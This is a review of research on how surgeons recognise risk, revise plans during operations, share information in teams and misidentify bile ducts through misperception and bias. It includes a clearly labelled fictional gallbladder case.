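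Different surgeons face different problems in the operating room, so observers there cannot tell whether two experts would slow down at the same point. St-Martin (2014) therefore showed ten expert surgeons the same edited videos of six keyhole gallbladder removals, an operation each had done more than 250 times. The study is reported in *Exploring a New Methodological Approach for Capturing the 'Slowing Down' Moments*, a thesis from Moulton's group. The surgeons thought aloud as if they were watching in the operating room, and the researchers searched the transcripts for moments of slowing down, using Moulton's descriptions as a guide.

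The method was more complicated than the researchers had expected, but it revealed many such moments, including some types that nobody had described before. Some would have been almost impossible to detect by watching a surgeon operate. For example, a surgeon may spot a critical structure and deliberately avoid it without any visible change in behaviour.

The researchers then compared the surgeons on a subset they called "moments of concern". They had hoped the experts would largely agree, which would have given them material for teaching and testing trainees. The experts agreed about some moments, but St-Martin reports that the main finding was how much they differed, and suggests there may be no "gold standard" of judgement to teach or test against.

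The Medical Council of Canada's later grant summary, *Towards an Assessment Tool for Surgical Judgement*, covers both the video study and a parallel one, in which experts thought aloud over CT scans of pancreatic cancers as if preparing to operate. Experts recognised the cues consistently but disagreed about what they implied for the patient. For instance, two surgeons might both notice that the tissue looks inflamed, but only one might think it a reason to worry.

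Some of this disagreement may be reasonable if each expert judged the case against their own "comfort boundary", as the surgeons in Dominguez and colleagues' study did. The video format may also have added to the disagreement, because the experts watched edited footage of patients they had not assessed and could not pull on the tissue to get a better view.

Software trained to recognise such moments would need examples that people had labelled. Labels for visible cues, such as bleeding or inflamed tissue, are likely to be more consistent than labels for "the surgeon should slow down here". If four of ten experts are concerned at some point in a video, a majority vote would label that point as safe. A developer could instead record that 40% were concerned, which keeps the disagreement in the data. These points about software are inferred from the study, which did not involve any software.

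A developer who relied on recordings of when surgeons actually slowed down, instead of on experts, would miss every moment at which the surgeon's behaviour did not visibly change. If a surgeon drifted through a dangerous step, the developer would wrongly count it as one that needed no special attention. Planned moments are easier to detect, because some come at a known stage of the operation and software can already identify stages.

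### Later tests and bodily measures

Most of the direct evidence for the model in surgery comes from Moulton's group. They chose surgeons with good reputations and had no comparison group, so they could not show that these surgeons slow down more often, or at better moments, than others. The interviews relied on what surgeons noticed and were willing to admit. The observations are stronger evidence that the four forms of slowing down occur, but they covered only five surgeons in one specialty.

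In *The process of slowing down in clinical reasoning during ultrasound consultations* (2020), Groenier, Christoph and colleagues applied the model to radiologists in Amsterdam. They observed 41 consultations by five radiologists, four of them residents, and counted a moment of slowing down only if an observer saw it and the radiologist confirmed it afterwards. They found such moments in 13 consultations. In one, a radiologist examining a woman's painful thumb saw an unexpected mass of small blood vessels and quickly changed the likely diagnosis to a rheumatic disease.

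The general idea therefore applied in another field, but the details differed. Groenier and colleagues needed a different set of forms, which they called shifting, checking, searching and focusing. They interviewed the radiologists before each consultation to look for planned triggers, but found none. An ultrasound examination rarely has a step as dangerous as cutting a duct, so radiologists may have less reason to plan triggers.

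Bodily measures could avoid the problems of self-report. In *How Does Surgeons' Autonomic Physiology Vary Intraoperatively?*, del Rosario, West and colleagues (2023) recorded the heartbeats of 26 surgeons, residents and nurses during 16 operations at a London transplant centre. Senior surgeons' hearts sped up more in high-risk operations than in low-risk ones, and more when they operated than when a resident did. Residents reacted less in high-risk operations than in low-risk ones, and about equally whoever operated.

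The researchers conclude that surgeons acquire a sensitivity to risk, which fits the slowing-down model. But the senior surgeons were also responsible for the patient, and that could raise their heart rate without any difference in skill. In high-risk operations, residents and nurses also tended to react less when the senior surgeon reacted more. This resembles the example of the resident who went on with her story while the patient bled, but the surgeons and residents took turns operating, which may explain part of the pattern.

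A faster heartbeat is also a poor way to identify a particular moment in an operation. In *Cardiac autonomic and cortisol stress responses to real operations in surgeons*, surgeons' heart rates were higher than normal throughout the first two hours of surgery. *The Impact of High Complexity Total Pelvic Exenteration on Surgeon Fatigue* found that heart-rate spikes matched significant events in very large pelvic operations. However, it followed only two surgeons, whose heart rates also rose more when they worked with junior trainees than with each other.

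Pupil size may follow mental effort more closely. It tracked effort across three phases of gallbladder removal in *Correlative Evaluation of Mental and Physical Workload of Laparoscopic Surgeons*, but it also changes with anxiety, stress and fatigue. *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery*, a review of workload measures, finds no measure that is continuous, non-invasive, sensitive, specific and valid in real operations. Even a perfect measure of effort would show only that the surgeon had slowed down, not whether they were right to do so or had understood the problem.

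The largest study to connect surgeons' bodily state with patient outcomes measured stress in the first five minutes of surgery. Jake Awtry and colleagues followed 793 operations by 38 senior surgeons in 14 departments, as HealthDay's *Increased Surgeon Stress Linked to Reduced Surgical Complications* (2025) reports. Patients had fewer major complications when the surgeon's heart rhythm showed more stress in those minutes, but their deaths and time in intensive care did not differ significantly. According to Cardiovascular Business' *Heart surgeons may deliver better outcomes during stressful procedures*, the researchers could not tell whether the stress itself or its cause explained the link. *A Familiar Working Environment Influences Surgeon’s Stress in the Operating Room*, which used the same five-minute window, explains that it captures the surgeon's state before events in the operation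 can affect it. A surgeon who begins alert may be readier to notice trouble, but most of the moments that Moulton and colleagues described come later. No study has yet shown that patients do better when their surgeons slow down at those moments.

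## How surgeons make sense of a problem and revise the plan

A surgeon may notice that something is wrong well before knowing what it is. For example, tissue may not separate where it should, or a duct may look too wide, and the plan made before the operation covers neither. The surgeon then has to work out what the finding means and whether the plan still applies, usually with instruments inside the patient.

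### The reconciliation cycle

Cristancho, Vanstone and colleagues (2013), in *When surgeons face intraoperative challenges*, studied how surgeons handle problems during operations at Western University in London, Ontario. They chose 32 cases likely to involve challenging situations, watched seven surgeons from various specialties operate, and interviewed them afterwards. Using grounded theory, they built a model with three parts linked in a cycle: assessing the situation, the reconciliation cycle, and implementing the planned course of action.

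Randell, Alvarado and colleagues (2015) summarise this process in *Impact of Robotic Surgery on Decision Making*. The surgeon assesses the situation with the preoperative plan in mind, reconciles new information with what they already know, and carries out a revised course of action. Surgeons seek out some of this information, for example by taking an X-ray, and pick up the rest by staying observant.

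In the reconciliation cycle, surgeons repeatedly gather and reinterpret information to fit what they find with what they planned. They may change either their interpretation or the plan. For example, a surgeon who finds an artery in an unexpected place may decide that it is a known variant and carry on, or may abandon the planned route.

Two transitions, active reconciliation and confirmatory reconciliation, connect the three parts. Judging only by their names, a surgeon in active reconciliation seems to be still looking for an explanation, while a surgeon in confirmatory reconciliation has one and checks it while starting to act on it. Confirmatory checks are common. Neurosurgical Atlas describes how, after sewing up the membrane around the brain, surgeons often test the seam by raising the pressure behind it, then watch for clear fluid until the operation ends.

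Surgeons keep acting during both transitions, though they may change what they are doing. Neurosurgical Atlas instead advises surgeons to stop at each decision point and ask what the problem is, how risky it is and how much time they have, though it adds that experienced surgeons can do this without pausing. Continuing has a clear advantage because some information comes only from operating. A surgeon has to move the gallbladder to see behind it, so a gentle pull both advances the operation and tests an idea about the anatomy, but it can also tear tissue.

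### Gaining and transforming information

Cristancho, Apramian and colleagues (2015), in *Thinking like an expert*, looked more closely at the reconciliation cycle, the middle of the model. They analysed 32 interviews, then held nine more about the most challenging cases in the collection. They concluded that surgeons in this cycle are repeatedly "gaining" and "transforming" information.

Surgeons can gain information by looking from another angle, taking an X-ray or asking someone. Transforming information seems to mean changing what it implies for the operation. For example, a surgeon might see that a duct is six millimetres wide and take it for a swollen cystic duct. If she later realises that it is the common bile duct, almost everything that follows from the same width changes.

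The researchers argue that transforming information requires a higher degree of awareness than current accounts of situation awareness cover. The standard definition (perceiving, understanding and anticipating) describes how well a surgeon grasps the situation at a given moment, but not how the surgeon comes to replace one interpretation of it with another.

A defender of the standard definition of situation awareness could reply that giving up an interpretation is just part of understanding, repeated when new information arrives. Interviews cannot settle whether the two are separate. The case for separating them would be stronger if surgeons who scored well on a standard test of situation awareness still failed to revise a mistaken interpretation. The distinction is useful even without that evidence, because a surgeon who lacks information needs different help from one who has misinterpreted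 it. Another scan may do little for the second surgeon, who could misinterpret that too.

### What makes a situation uncertain

The same group also studied what experienced surgeons do when they are unsure, in *Understanding Clinical Uncertainty* (Cristancho, Apramian and colleagues, 2013). They observed operations and interviewed surgeons in 26 cases that seven surgeons had picked out beforehand as "likely challenging". They first used an existing theory to find moments of uncertainty, then looked for what it had missed. The theory's concepts applied to surgery, but the researchers had to add new ones and rearrange the old, grouping the results under two new themes, recognising uncertainty and responding to it.

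The surgeons said a situation was uncertain mainly when it was new to them, or when they found it hard to predict the outcome or decide what to do. These do not always occur together, so a surgeon can respond well to uncertainty without resolving it. Neurosurgical Atlas gives the example of a patient whose blood pressure suddenly drops while the surgeon is tunnelling a catheter towards the abdomen. The surgeon may have injured any of several organs and cannot tell which, but it may still be clear that the procedure has to stop.

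Choosing likely challenges in advance was a sensible way to find uncertainty, but it misses most surprises in operations that nobody expected to be hard. The Toronto surgeon who said that bile duct injuries happen in "easy gall bladders" was worried about such operations.

### Seven surgeons at one university

Seven surgeons are enough to show that a way of working exists, but not that surgeons in general share it. If one surgeon in ten worked quite differently, a random sample of seven would miss all of them 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). These seven were also not a random sample, since they taught at one university and may have learned their habits from one another.

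The three studies also support each other less than independent studies would, because they may share data. Both of the 2013 papers concern seven surgeons from various specialties, quite possibly the same seven. The 2015 paper analyses 32 interviews, and the original model was based on 32 cases. If the data are the same, the 2015 paper refines the model but does not replicate it. Other researchers have since adopted the cycle as a description. For example, *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* restates it from an earlier review without testing it further.

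All the surgeons were experienced, so the studies cannot show whether trainees reconcile information differently, a question Cristancho and colleagues leave to further research. The researchers could check what the surgeons did by watching the operations, but they relied on interviews afterwards to learn what the surgeons thought, and hindsight may have made that thinking seem more orderly than it was. The model describes how surgeons reach a revised plan, but a surgeon could go through the cycle several times and still reach the wrong plan.

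### An invented case, turn by turn

The following case is fictional. A surgeon is removing a 58-year-old man's gallbladder two months after it became inflamed. An ultrasound at the time showed gallstones and a main bile duct of normal width. The surgeon plans an ordinary keyhole removal and will X-ray the ducts if needed.

The surgeon expects a few light adhesions. Instead, the omentum covers the gallbladder, and the first part of the small intestine is stuck to the gallbladder's neck. To find out how firm the scar is, she starts peeling at the far end, away from the ducts. The omentum comes off easily, but the tissue gets harder towards the neck. She still means to remove the whole gallbladder, but decides to stay close to its wall and asks the nurse to get the X-ray equipment ready.

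She expects a cystic duct two or three millimetres wide at the neck of the gallbladder, but the tube she uncovers is twice that. She takes it for a cystic duct swollen by inflammation, and pulls the gallbladder hard to one side to look behind it. The anaesthetist tells her that the patient's heart rate has fallen to 38 and his blood pressure is dropping. She lets go, and the team lowers the gas pressure in his abdomen, because stretching the abdominal lining can slow the heart. He recovers within a minute. With less gas she has less room to see, so instead of pulling again for a better view, she turns to the X-ray.

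She does not want to cut into a tube she cannot identify, so she injects the dye into the gallbladder through a needle. She expects it to run through the cystic duct into the main duct, making both visible, but it stays in the gallbladder. She moves the needle and tries again, with the same result, so something must be blocking the way out. Meanwhile, another nurse takes a call from the laboratory. That morning's blood test shows a high level of bilirubin, a pigment that builds up when bile cannot drain properly.

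Until now, the surgeon has had a harmless explanation for each finding. She attributed the wide tube to inflammation and the trapped dye to a stone in the neck of the gallbladder. The blood test suggests that the findings are connected. The patient may have Mirizzi syndrome, with a large stone pressing on the main bile duct and scar tissue holding the duct against the gallbladder. If so, the wide tube is probably the main duct. The surgeon therefore stops trying to locate the cystic duct and considers how to finish the operation without touching the wide tube.

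She calls a colleague and asks what he sees, without telling him what she thinks. He also suspects the main duct. They agree to open the gallbladder well away from it, take out the stone and leave behind the part of the neck that is stuck to the duct. With the stone gone, she expects a narrow opening inside the neck and at most a trickle of bile. A strong flow would mean that the stone had worn a hole into the main duct, and she would need a specialist. She sees a trickle, closes the opening from the inside and presses a clean swab against it. The swab shows no bile, so she leaves a drain and finishes.

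Moving the needle fits active reconciliation, and pressing the swab fits confirmatory reconciliation. Real cases are rarely this clear. The laboratory might have called an hour later, and the surgeon might already have clipped her "swollen cystic duct".

### What the rest of the team knows

In the invented case, the anaesthetist and a nurse each supplied a fact that the surgeon could not see on her screen. Interviews with operating teams suggest that this is normal. For *Adaptive coordination in surgical teams*, Bogdanovic, Perry and colleagues (2015) interviewed 17 surgeons and 16 nurses at three Swiss hospitals. They describe the plan the team discusses beforehand as a template that members compare with what happens in the operation. Surgeons in the reconciliation cycle make the same comparison, but in this account everyone in the room can make it.

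If the team has already discussed alternatives, it can switch to one of them fairly easily. Otherwise the surgeon may have to interrupt the operation to discuss what to do or to get advice from a more experienced colleague. One surgeon told the researchers that it was wrong to decide alone at such a moment.

Other members of the team also revise their plans. The nurse anaesthetists in *Managing complexity in the operating room* said they watched trends in vital signs so they could respond quickly, and prepared a plan B and sometimes a plan C. One gave the example of a dehydrated 82-year-old woman about to have major surgery. While positioning her, the nurse finds candy under her pillow, which a surgeon studying the scans would not know about. Patients normally fast before an anaesthetic because food in the stomach can end up in the lungs, so the nurse now faces "a completely different scenario".

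Surgeons learn some of this by listening. One surgeon in the Swiss study described hearing the monitor slow down behind the drape, where an inexperienced anaesthesia trainee was sitting. For the rest, they rely on people to speak up, which does not always happen. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* points out, for example, that assistants may stay silent because they are often the least experienced or least regular members of the team. Bogdanovic and colleagues interviewed no anaesthetists and watched no operations, so their findings describe how surgeons and nurses believe a team should share information, and teams may sometimes do worse in practice.

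Sharing everything would not help either. Randell, Honey and colleagues (2016), in *Embedding robotic surgery into routine practice and impacts on communication*, apply the theory of distributed situation awareness, in which different people know different parts of the situation. In heart surgery, for example, the surgeon and the perfusionist, who runs the heart-lung machine, each have only part of the information they need and exchange it aloud. One person can make up for what another has missed if they know which changes the other needs to hear about. The surgeon in the invented case needed to know that the patient's heart had slowed, but not every drug the anaesthetist then gave.

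People who share all the facts may still disagree about what the problem is. *From problem solving to problem definition* (Cristancho, Lingard and Regehr, 2016) retells the story of a surgeon who was due to remove all the organs in a man's pelvis and wanted him to have chemotherapy first. The oncologist refused because he considered the patient "not reliable". The surgeon admitted the man to hospital early and argued that he was now very reliable because he was staying there. The oncologist gave the chemotherapy but objected that what is good for one patient may not be good for society, and the surgeon began to feel torn about the cost.

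The surgeon first saw the problem as one of preparing for an operation, then of access to treatment, then of managing colleagues, and finally of ethics. He compared himself to a rock climber, for whom each move "opens up what you can see at another moment". This happened before the operation, when there was time to argue. But a similar disagreement could arise during an operation, if an anaesthetist wanted to finish because the patient was unstable and the surgeon wanted ten more minutes to close a leaking duct.

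### When the surgeon sits apart

In robotic surgery, the surgeon works from a console away from the operating table, with a magnified three-dimensional view, while other staff stay beside the patient. Working at this distance shows how much information surgeons normally pick up just by standing at the table.

For their 2015 study, Randell and colleagues interviewed 44 people with experience of robotic surgery at nine English hospitals, including 12 surgeons and 5 trainee surgeons. Most of the surgeons thought the console could reduce their situation awareness, and described "tunnel vision". One said he could ask the assistant to suck away fluid and not know that the assistant was struggling. On one occasion, the robot's arms nearly hit a patient's head before a nurse intervened. Staff at the table described themselves as the "surgeon's eyes and ears". They told the surgeon about the robot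 more often than about the patient's condition, which the researchers had not expected.

Surgeons at a console pick up less information without effort, so they have to ask for more of it. Only two surgeons thought their awareness had not suffered. One still listened to the team's banter, and the other made a point of asking how the patient was. Surgeons also have to replace gestures with speech. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* cites a study in which nonverbal communication made up 66% of the interaction between the surgeon and the assistant, who shared the console view, but only 25% between the surgeon and the scrub nurse. The review *What do nurses experience in communication when assisting in robotic surgery* describes the added burden on nurses, who must keep the patient safe while anticipating what a distant surgeon will need.

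None of the surgeons considered the loss of touch a significant problem. Some had snapped stitches at first, but they soon learned to judge tension by eye, and several said that keyhole surgery had prepared them for working with less touch. Way and colleagues, however, considered the loss of touch the most serious handicap of keyhole surgery. The surgeons' confidence does not refute this view, because surgeons notice a snapped stitch but may never learn about a hidden structure that their fingers would have found.

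Opinions differed on whether the console helps surgeons revise a plan. Some staff said a surgeon at the console could "take five minutes" to think, with less pressure than in keyhole surgery. One surgeon thought he might persist too long because he lost track of time.

The interviewers told participants their own theories and asked for reactions, which may have encouraged agreement, and the interviews covered only bowel surgery. An international survey of 152 gynaecological cancer surgeons and trainees, *Robotic Surgery from a Gynaecological Oncology Perspective*, found less concern. Only 32% agreed that robotic surgery had harmed situation awareness compared with keyhole surgery, and people with more robotic experience were less likely to agree. Men's odds of reporting harm were about six times women's. The console is unlikely to explain so large a gap, which suggests the answers partly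 reflect how people judge or describe their own awareness.

### Recognition and reconciliation compared

In both Klein's recognition-primed model and the reconciliation cycle, experienced people begin by assessing the situation rather than listing options, and may act before they are certain. In Klein's model, experts also look for more information and reassess when a situation is unfamiliar or doesn't match their expectations. The reconciliation cycle could be a detailed account of that part of the model.

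Even so, the cycle includes the surgeon's plan, which Klein's model leaves out. A surgeon has usually studied the patient's scans and has clear expectations to revise, whereas a fire commander often arrives knowing little about the building. The cycle also gives more attention to how people reinterpret what they already know. In Klein's model, an expert who abandons one interpretation typically recognises another familiar type of situation. In the cycle, a surgeon might instead gradually build an interpretation that matches no case they have seen before.

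*Decision Fatigue in the Attending Surgeon* similarly distinguishes perceptual decisions, such as identifying a structure, from conceptual ones, which combine several sources of information and put more load on working memory. In the invented case, taking the wide tube for a swollen cystic duct was a perceptual decision, while connecting its width with the trapped dye and the blood test was a conceptual one. But a surgeon who knew Mirizzi syndrome well might have recognised that combination immediately, so a single episode can fit both models.

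We can't tell from the existing studies which account is right. Both groups chose difficult cases, but Klein and his colleagues classified individual decision points, while Cristancho and colleagues described how surgeons work through a challenge. If a surgeon made 95 of 100 decisions by recognition and puzzled over the other five, each group could have correctly described the part it studied.

An experiment could test whether surgeons combine weak clues, as the reconciliation cycle implies, or keep to the first situation they recognise until something plainly contradicts it. Surgeons would see three weak clues in a simulated operation. If each clue alone led 10% of surgeons to change the plan, and surgeons judged each clue separately, about 27% would change it after seeing all three (1 − 0.9³). A figure of 70% would suggest that they were combining the clues. A figure near 27%, with most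 surgeons changing the plan only after one unmistakable sign, would favour the second, simpler explanation. The combination of clues would have to be new to the surgeons, because otherwise they might recognise it from experience.

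## When surgical intuition is reliable and how it fails

A surgeon can recognise a situation, or patiently reconcile the findings with the plan, and still reach the wrong answer. Designers of tools for the operating room need to know which decisions surgeons are likely to get wrong. A tool that questions surgeons may be worth the interruption for decisions they often get wrong without knowing it, but it will mostly interrupt them for nothing if they are nearly always right.

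Klein and other naturalistic researchers study why experts' intuition succeeds, while psychologists in the heuristics-and-biases tradition, such as Daniel Kahneman, study how mental shortcuts (heuristics) can lead experts to make systematic errors (biases).

### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Kahneman and Klein compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), expecting to disagree, and found that they mostly agreed. They had started from very different experiences. Klein had met fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt that he knew each candidate.

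Researchers in the two traditions also judge experts by different standards. Naturalistic researchers usually compare experts with their peers, while those in Kahneman's tradition prefer to compare them with a statistical formula that makes the best use of the same information. The best surgeon in a department could therefore still be less accurate than the formula.

Kahneman and Klein both accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which a cue brings back something the expert has stored in memory. They argue that such intuition deserves trust only when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough that the cues an expert can observe have a stable relationship to what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

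Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Interviewers identified the cues by asking about specific cases, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Stock traders fail the first condition, because share prices already reflect any useful public information.

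People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments where this happens. They retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to confirm his hunches, but he gave them the disease by doing so because he did not wash his hands.

Kahneman and Klein consider medicine a fairly regular environment, but they think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. A surgeon's intuition may therefore deserve trust when she controls bleeding but not when she predicts a leak.

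### What surgeons learn from their results

The two conditions can be applied to decisions in a gallbladder operation. Most of these decisions have valid cues, since anatomy is fairly regular, but the feedback varies widely:

| Decision | Result if it is wrong | When the surgeon finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing on a small bleeding artery | Bleeding continues | Within minutes |
| Pulling harder on stuck tissue | The tissue tears | Usually at once |
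| Closing the stump after partial removal | Bile leaks | Days later |
| Using heat close to the main bile duct | The duct scars and narrows | Months or years later, if at all |
| Converting to open surgery | The patient has a larger wound for no benefit | Almost never |

By this reasoning, surgeons' intuition should be best for bleeding, because they see it often and can watch whether it stops. But this feedback covers only the immediate goal of stopping the bleeding. In 22% of the injuries that Way and colleagues analysed, the surgeon had damaged the side of the common hepatic duct without cutting through it. In about a quarter of these cases, the surgeon caused the damage with clips and heat while trying to control bleeding. A surgeon who does this may see the bleeding stop and consider the decision a success, although the duct will later narrow.

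Late feedback may also go to someone other than the surgeon who operated. The patients in the series had been referred to Way and colleagues for assessment or treatment, so the people best placed to learn from the injury were often not those who had caused it. Pathologists did not provide the missing feedback either. In the most common type of injury, a piece of the main duct was removed with the gallbladder, but the pathologist never discovered this independently.

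When surgeons do learn of a bad result, they may explain it away. *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings* (Aylmore, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 40 neurosurgeons and orthopaedic surgeons, who were more likely to attribute an operation's result to the patient's psychology if the operation failed than if it succeeded.

Rare injuries are especially hard to learn from. Suppose cutting before the critical view of safety is complete doubles the risk of a major duct injury, from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. Over a career of 2,000 gallbladder removals, surgeons who waited for the view would average two injuries, and those who routinely cut early would average four. About a quarter of those who cut early would still have two or fewer, and might reasonably conclude their habit was safe. Every uneventful operation would seem to confirm that conclusion, which makes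 this part of surgery "wicked" in Kahneman and Klein's sense.

A surgeon can also learn too much from one bad result. Aylmore and colleagues describe a study of 282 colorectal surgeons, some of whom had patients with leaks from bowel joins that the surgeon had not tested. Afterwards, 36% of the surgeons increased their leak testing by at least five per cent. The reviewers class this as recency bias, which means giving too much weight to recent events. It could equally be sensible learning, and we would need to know the right amount of testing to tell which it was.

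### Why surgeons cut the wrong duct

Way and colleagues tried to find where surgeons' thinking went wrong in 252 duct injuries. They divided performance into perception, knowledge and decision-making, and action. For each case, they compared what the surgeon apparently believed with what the X-rays, the repair operation and sometimes a video showed. Many surgeons dictated their reports before anyone suspected an injury, so hindsight did not influence what they recorded.

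The researchers counted an injury as misperception if the surgeon deliberately cut one duct believing it was another, or damaged an unseen duct believing it was a safe distance away. They counted an injury as an error of knowledge or judgement if the surgeon departed from the standard way of operating, or should not have attempted a keyhole operation. Clumsy dissection, such as accidentally burning a duct the surgeon had already identified, counted as a failure of skill. On these criteria, misperception was the primary cause of 97% of the injuries and failure of skill was the primary cause of 3%. Errors of knowledge or judgement contributed to some injuries, but the researchers did not consider them the primary cause of any.

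The 97% figure depends partly on how the researchers separated misperception from poor judgement. A surgeon who cuts a duct before checking it properly has misperceived the anatomy, but has also decided that the evidence was good enough, which a stricter reviewer could call poor judgement. The finding that technique was rarely the cause is more secure, because the 22 videos showed little bleeding and clean dissection. However, the same researchers assessed the surgeons' skill, and they already knew each operation's outcome.

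The figure also should not be applied to other operations. Aylmore and colleagues cite a study of 5,256 operations of various kinds, in which researchers attributed only 38 of 182 adverse events (21%) to cognitive biases. Way and colleagues themselves warn that misperception does not explain every surgical complication.

Misidentifying the duct has been compared to a well-known illusion. Three black discs, each with a wedge missing, are arranged so that most people see a bright white triangle between them. There is no triangle, and knowing this does not make it disappear. In the same way, a surgeon looking for the cystic duct sees a few edges through fat and scar tissue, and the brain fills in the rest to match the arrangement it expects. This happens before conscious thought, so the surgeon experiences it as simply seeing the duct.

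A mistaken recognition therefore feels like a correct one. Kahneman and Klein argue that, in general, people cannot tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill, and that their confidence depends more on how well the information fits together than on its quality. In these injuries, the information fits together very well, but the same adhesions make the main duct seem to run into the gallbladder and move with it, so the duct's movement adds far less evidence than it seems to.

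This is a serious problem for a model of decision making built on recognition. In Klein's model, experts protect themselves by simulating an action before taking it. But a surgeon who has mistaken another duct for the cystic duct will find no fault with the plan when she imagines clipping and cutting it, because she imagines it with the same mistake. The other protection is noticing something unexpected. Surgeons did so in many of these operations, but they often found innocent explanations for what they saw. In 88 cases, the surgeon noticed an extra tube or leaking bile, and in 33 of those still misread the anatomy. Another 57 operative reports, or 22% of the whole series, mentioned nothing unusual.

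Surgeons often missed the injury even after changing their view. In 33 cases they converted to open surgery because they could not see well, and they discovered the injury in only six. The upper end of the cut duct was visible in eight of the videos, and four surgeons noticed it. The researchers found no difference between the videos that explained why the other four did not.

The clearest evidence that surgeons' existing beliefs affect their judgement comes from how they read X-rays of the bile ducts. In the series, 43 routine X-rays showed the injury, usually because the dye did not fill the ducts above it, and surgeons interpreted nine of them (21%) correctly. When they ordered an X-ray because they suspected an injury, they detected it in 17 of 18 cases (94%). Some of the suspected injuries may have been more obvious. The series may also underrepresent correct readings of routine X-rays,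 because patients whose surgeons read one correctly and avoided serious harm were less likely to be referred. Still, it is hard to attribute such a large difference entirely to these factors.

In *Influence of Confirmation Bias on Intra-Operative Identification of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, Stewart and Way later examined 280 injuries for confirmation bias, the tendency to notice findings that support a belief and ignore those that contradict it. Way and colleagues had hoped that teaching surgeons specific warning signs would help, but noted that training against such biases in other high-risk occupations had produced disappointing, short-lived results. They expected more from technology, and wanted a simpler way than X-ray or ultrasound to locate the ducts during an operation.

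### Biases found after a bad outcome

Aylmore and colleagues screened more than 20,000 titles and abstracts for a systematic review of bias among surgeons, published in *Annals of Surgery*. They included 21 studies, which together identified 38 biases and heuristics. Confirmation bias appeared most often, in seven studies. Anchoring, which means relying too heavily on the first piece of information, appeared in five. Two analyses of general surgery cases linked anchoring and overconfidence with serious complications, and one also linked both with deaths.

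The reviewers rate this evidence as low quality. About half of the studies were surveys, many of them about hypothetical patients, and researchers often attributed biases to cases without examining what caused them. Results also conflicted. One team added details to written cases to provoke anchoring, confirmation bias and availability bias (judging by whatever comes easily to mind), but the 73 surgeons who read them did not significantly change their decisions.

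Experiments give firmer evidence, because researchers can define the error before they see the results. In one, orthopaedic surgeons given cases with an incorrect referral diagnosis showed confirmation bias in 26.3% of their initial diagnoses and 19.5% of their final ones. In another, surgeons often missed things outside their focus, and missed more when their mental load was higher. These experiments show that surgeons are prone to such errors, but not how many injuries result from them.

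Knowing that a case ended badly can apparently make ordinary reasoning look biased, which weakens studies that look for biases after a complication. *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues, 2017) asked 37 physicians to identify biases in eight ambiguous cases. The physicians belonged to a society devoted to improving diagnosis, but they could not agree on which biases were present. They also found twice as many when the outcome implied that the diagnosis had been wrong.

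Reviewers can easily attribute a bad outcome to bias because there are labels for opposite decisions. When a patient gets worse, a reviewer can call the decision commission bias (a tendency to act when waiting would be better) if the surgeon operated again, or omission bias if the surgeon waited. Three of the studies in Aylmore and colleagues' review reported both. *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum* describes 24 trainees who presented cases that had gone wrong and used a reference list to look for biases in them. All 24 found at least one, with an average of 3.7 per case, so the exercise could not separate biased decisions from sound ones that turned out badly.

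It would be fairer to search successful operations for errors as well as failed ones. *Cognition errors in the treatment course of patients with anastomotic failure* (Vogel and Vogel, 2019) followed 230 bowel operations and examined the 17 in which the join leaked. To show that the errors it identified had contributed to the leaks, reviewers who did not know the outcomes would have to search the other 213 operations just as thoroughly. If surgeons had "anchored" in half of the leaks and half of the successes, anchoring would not explain the leaks.

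Hindsight also affects Way and colleagues' work, but it affects some conclusions more than others. The surgeon almost certainly cut the main duct believing it to be the cystic duct, since the surgeon's own report describes the belief and the repair shows what was cut. The claim that confirmation bias kept the surgeon from noticing is an interpretation. The clues on the videos look obvious to someone who knows where the duct was, and surgeons may see similar oddities in many operations that end well.

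### Pressure, emotion and other people

Some influences on surgeons' decisions have little to do with perception or reasoning. In *First, Do No Harm*, Leung, Luu and Regehr (2012) interviewed 39 surgeons at four Toronto hospitals about competing priorities during operations. The surgeons readily admitted that outside pressures, such as the need to get through the day's cases, affected their decisions, but they were less willing to discuss money or differences in authority. Interviews will therefore tend to understate those two influences, and a designer who asks surgeons why they continued a difficult dissection may hear only the reasons they are comfortable giving.

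*Factors That Influence Intraoperative Decision-Making among Pediatric Neurosurgeons* (2022) is based on interviews with 26 surgeons from 12 countries about what they consider when something unexpected happens. The resulting model divides these considerations into concrete data, which are biological and technological, and contextual data, which include emotions, relationships, culture and the surgeon's own characteristics. Both affect how the surgeon assesses risk. According to YFile, York University's news site, these surgeons consider the whole child and the family as well as the tumour, because a decision during the operation can leave a child unable to speak, walk or see.

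Some of these influences are compatible with good judgement. A surgeon who leaves a little tumour behind to protect a child's speech is considering what matters to the patient, unlike one who hurries because the next patient is waiting. Fear of looking incompetent could help or harm, since it might make one surgeon check twice and stop another from calling a colleague.

Surgeons who have the same information can also differ in their attitudes to risk. Aylmore and colleagues describe a survey of 1,769 general surgeons in which risk-averse surgeons were less likely than risk-seeking ones to recommend an operation for identical conditions. A tool trained only on past decisions would learn these differences along with the surgeons' knowledge.

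### Errors that a tool could catch in principle

Kahneman and Klein say algorithms clearly outperform people in two situations: when cues are so weak that people struggle to find them or use them consistently, and when the environment is highly predictable and people fail only because their attention occasionally lapses. They cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, in which formulas did better than professionals in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. Most of these formulas were much simpler than software that interprets video, but Kahneman and Klein's reasoning suggests that a tool would add least where surgeons already have strong cues and prompt feedback, as with ordinary bleeding.

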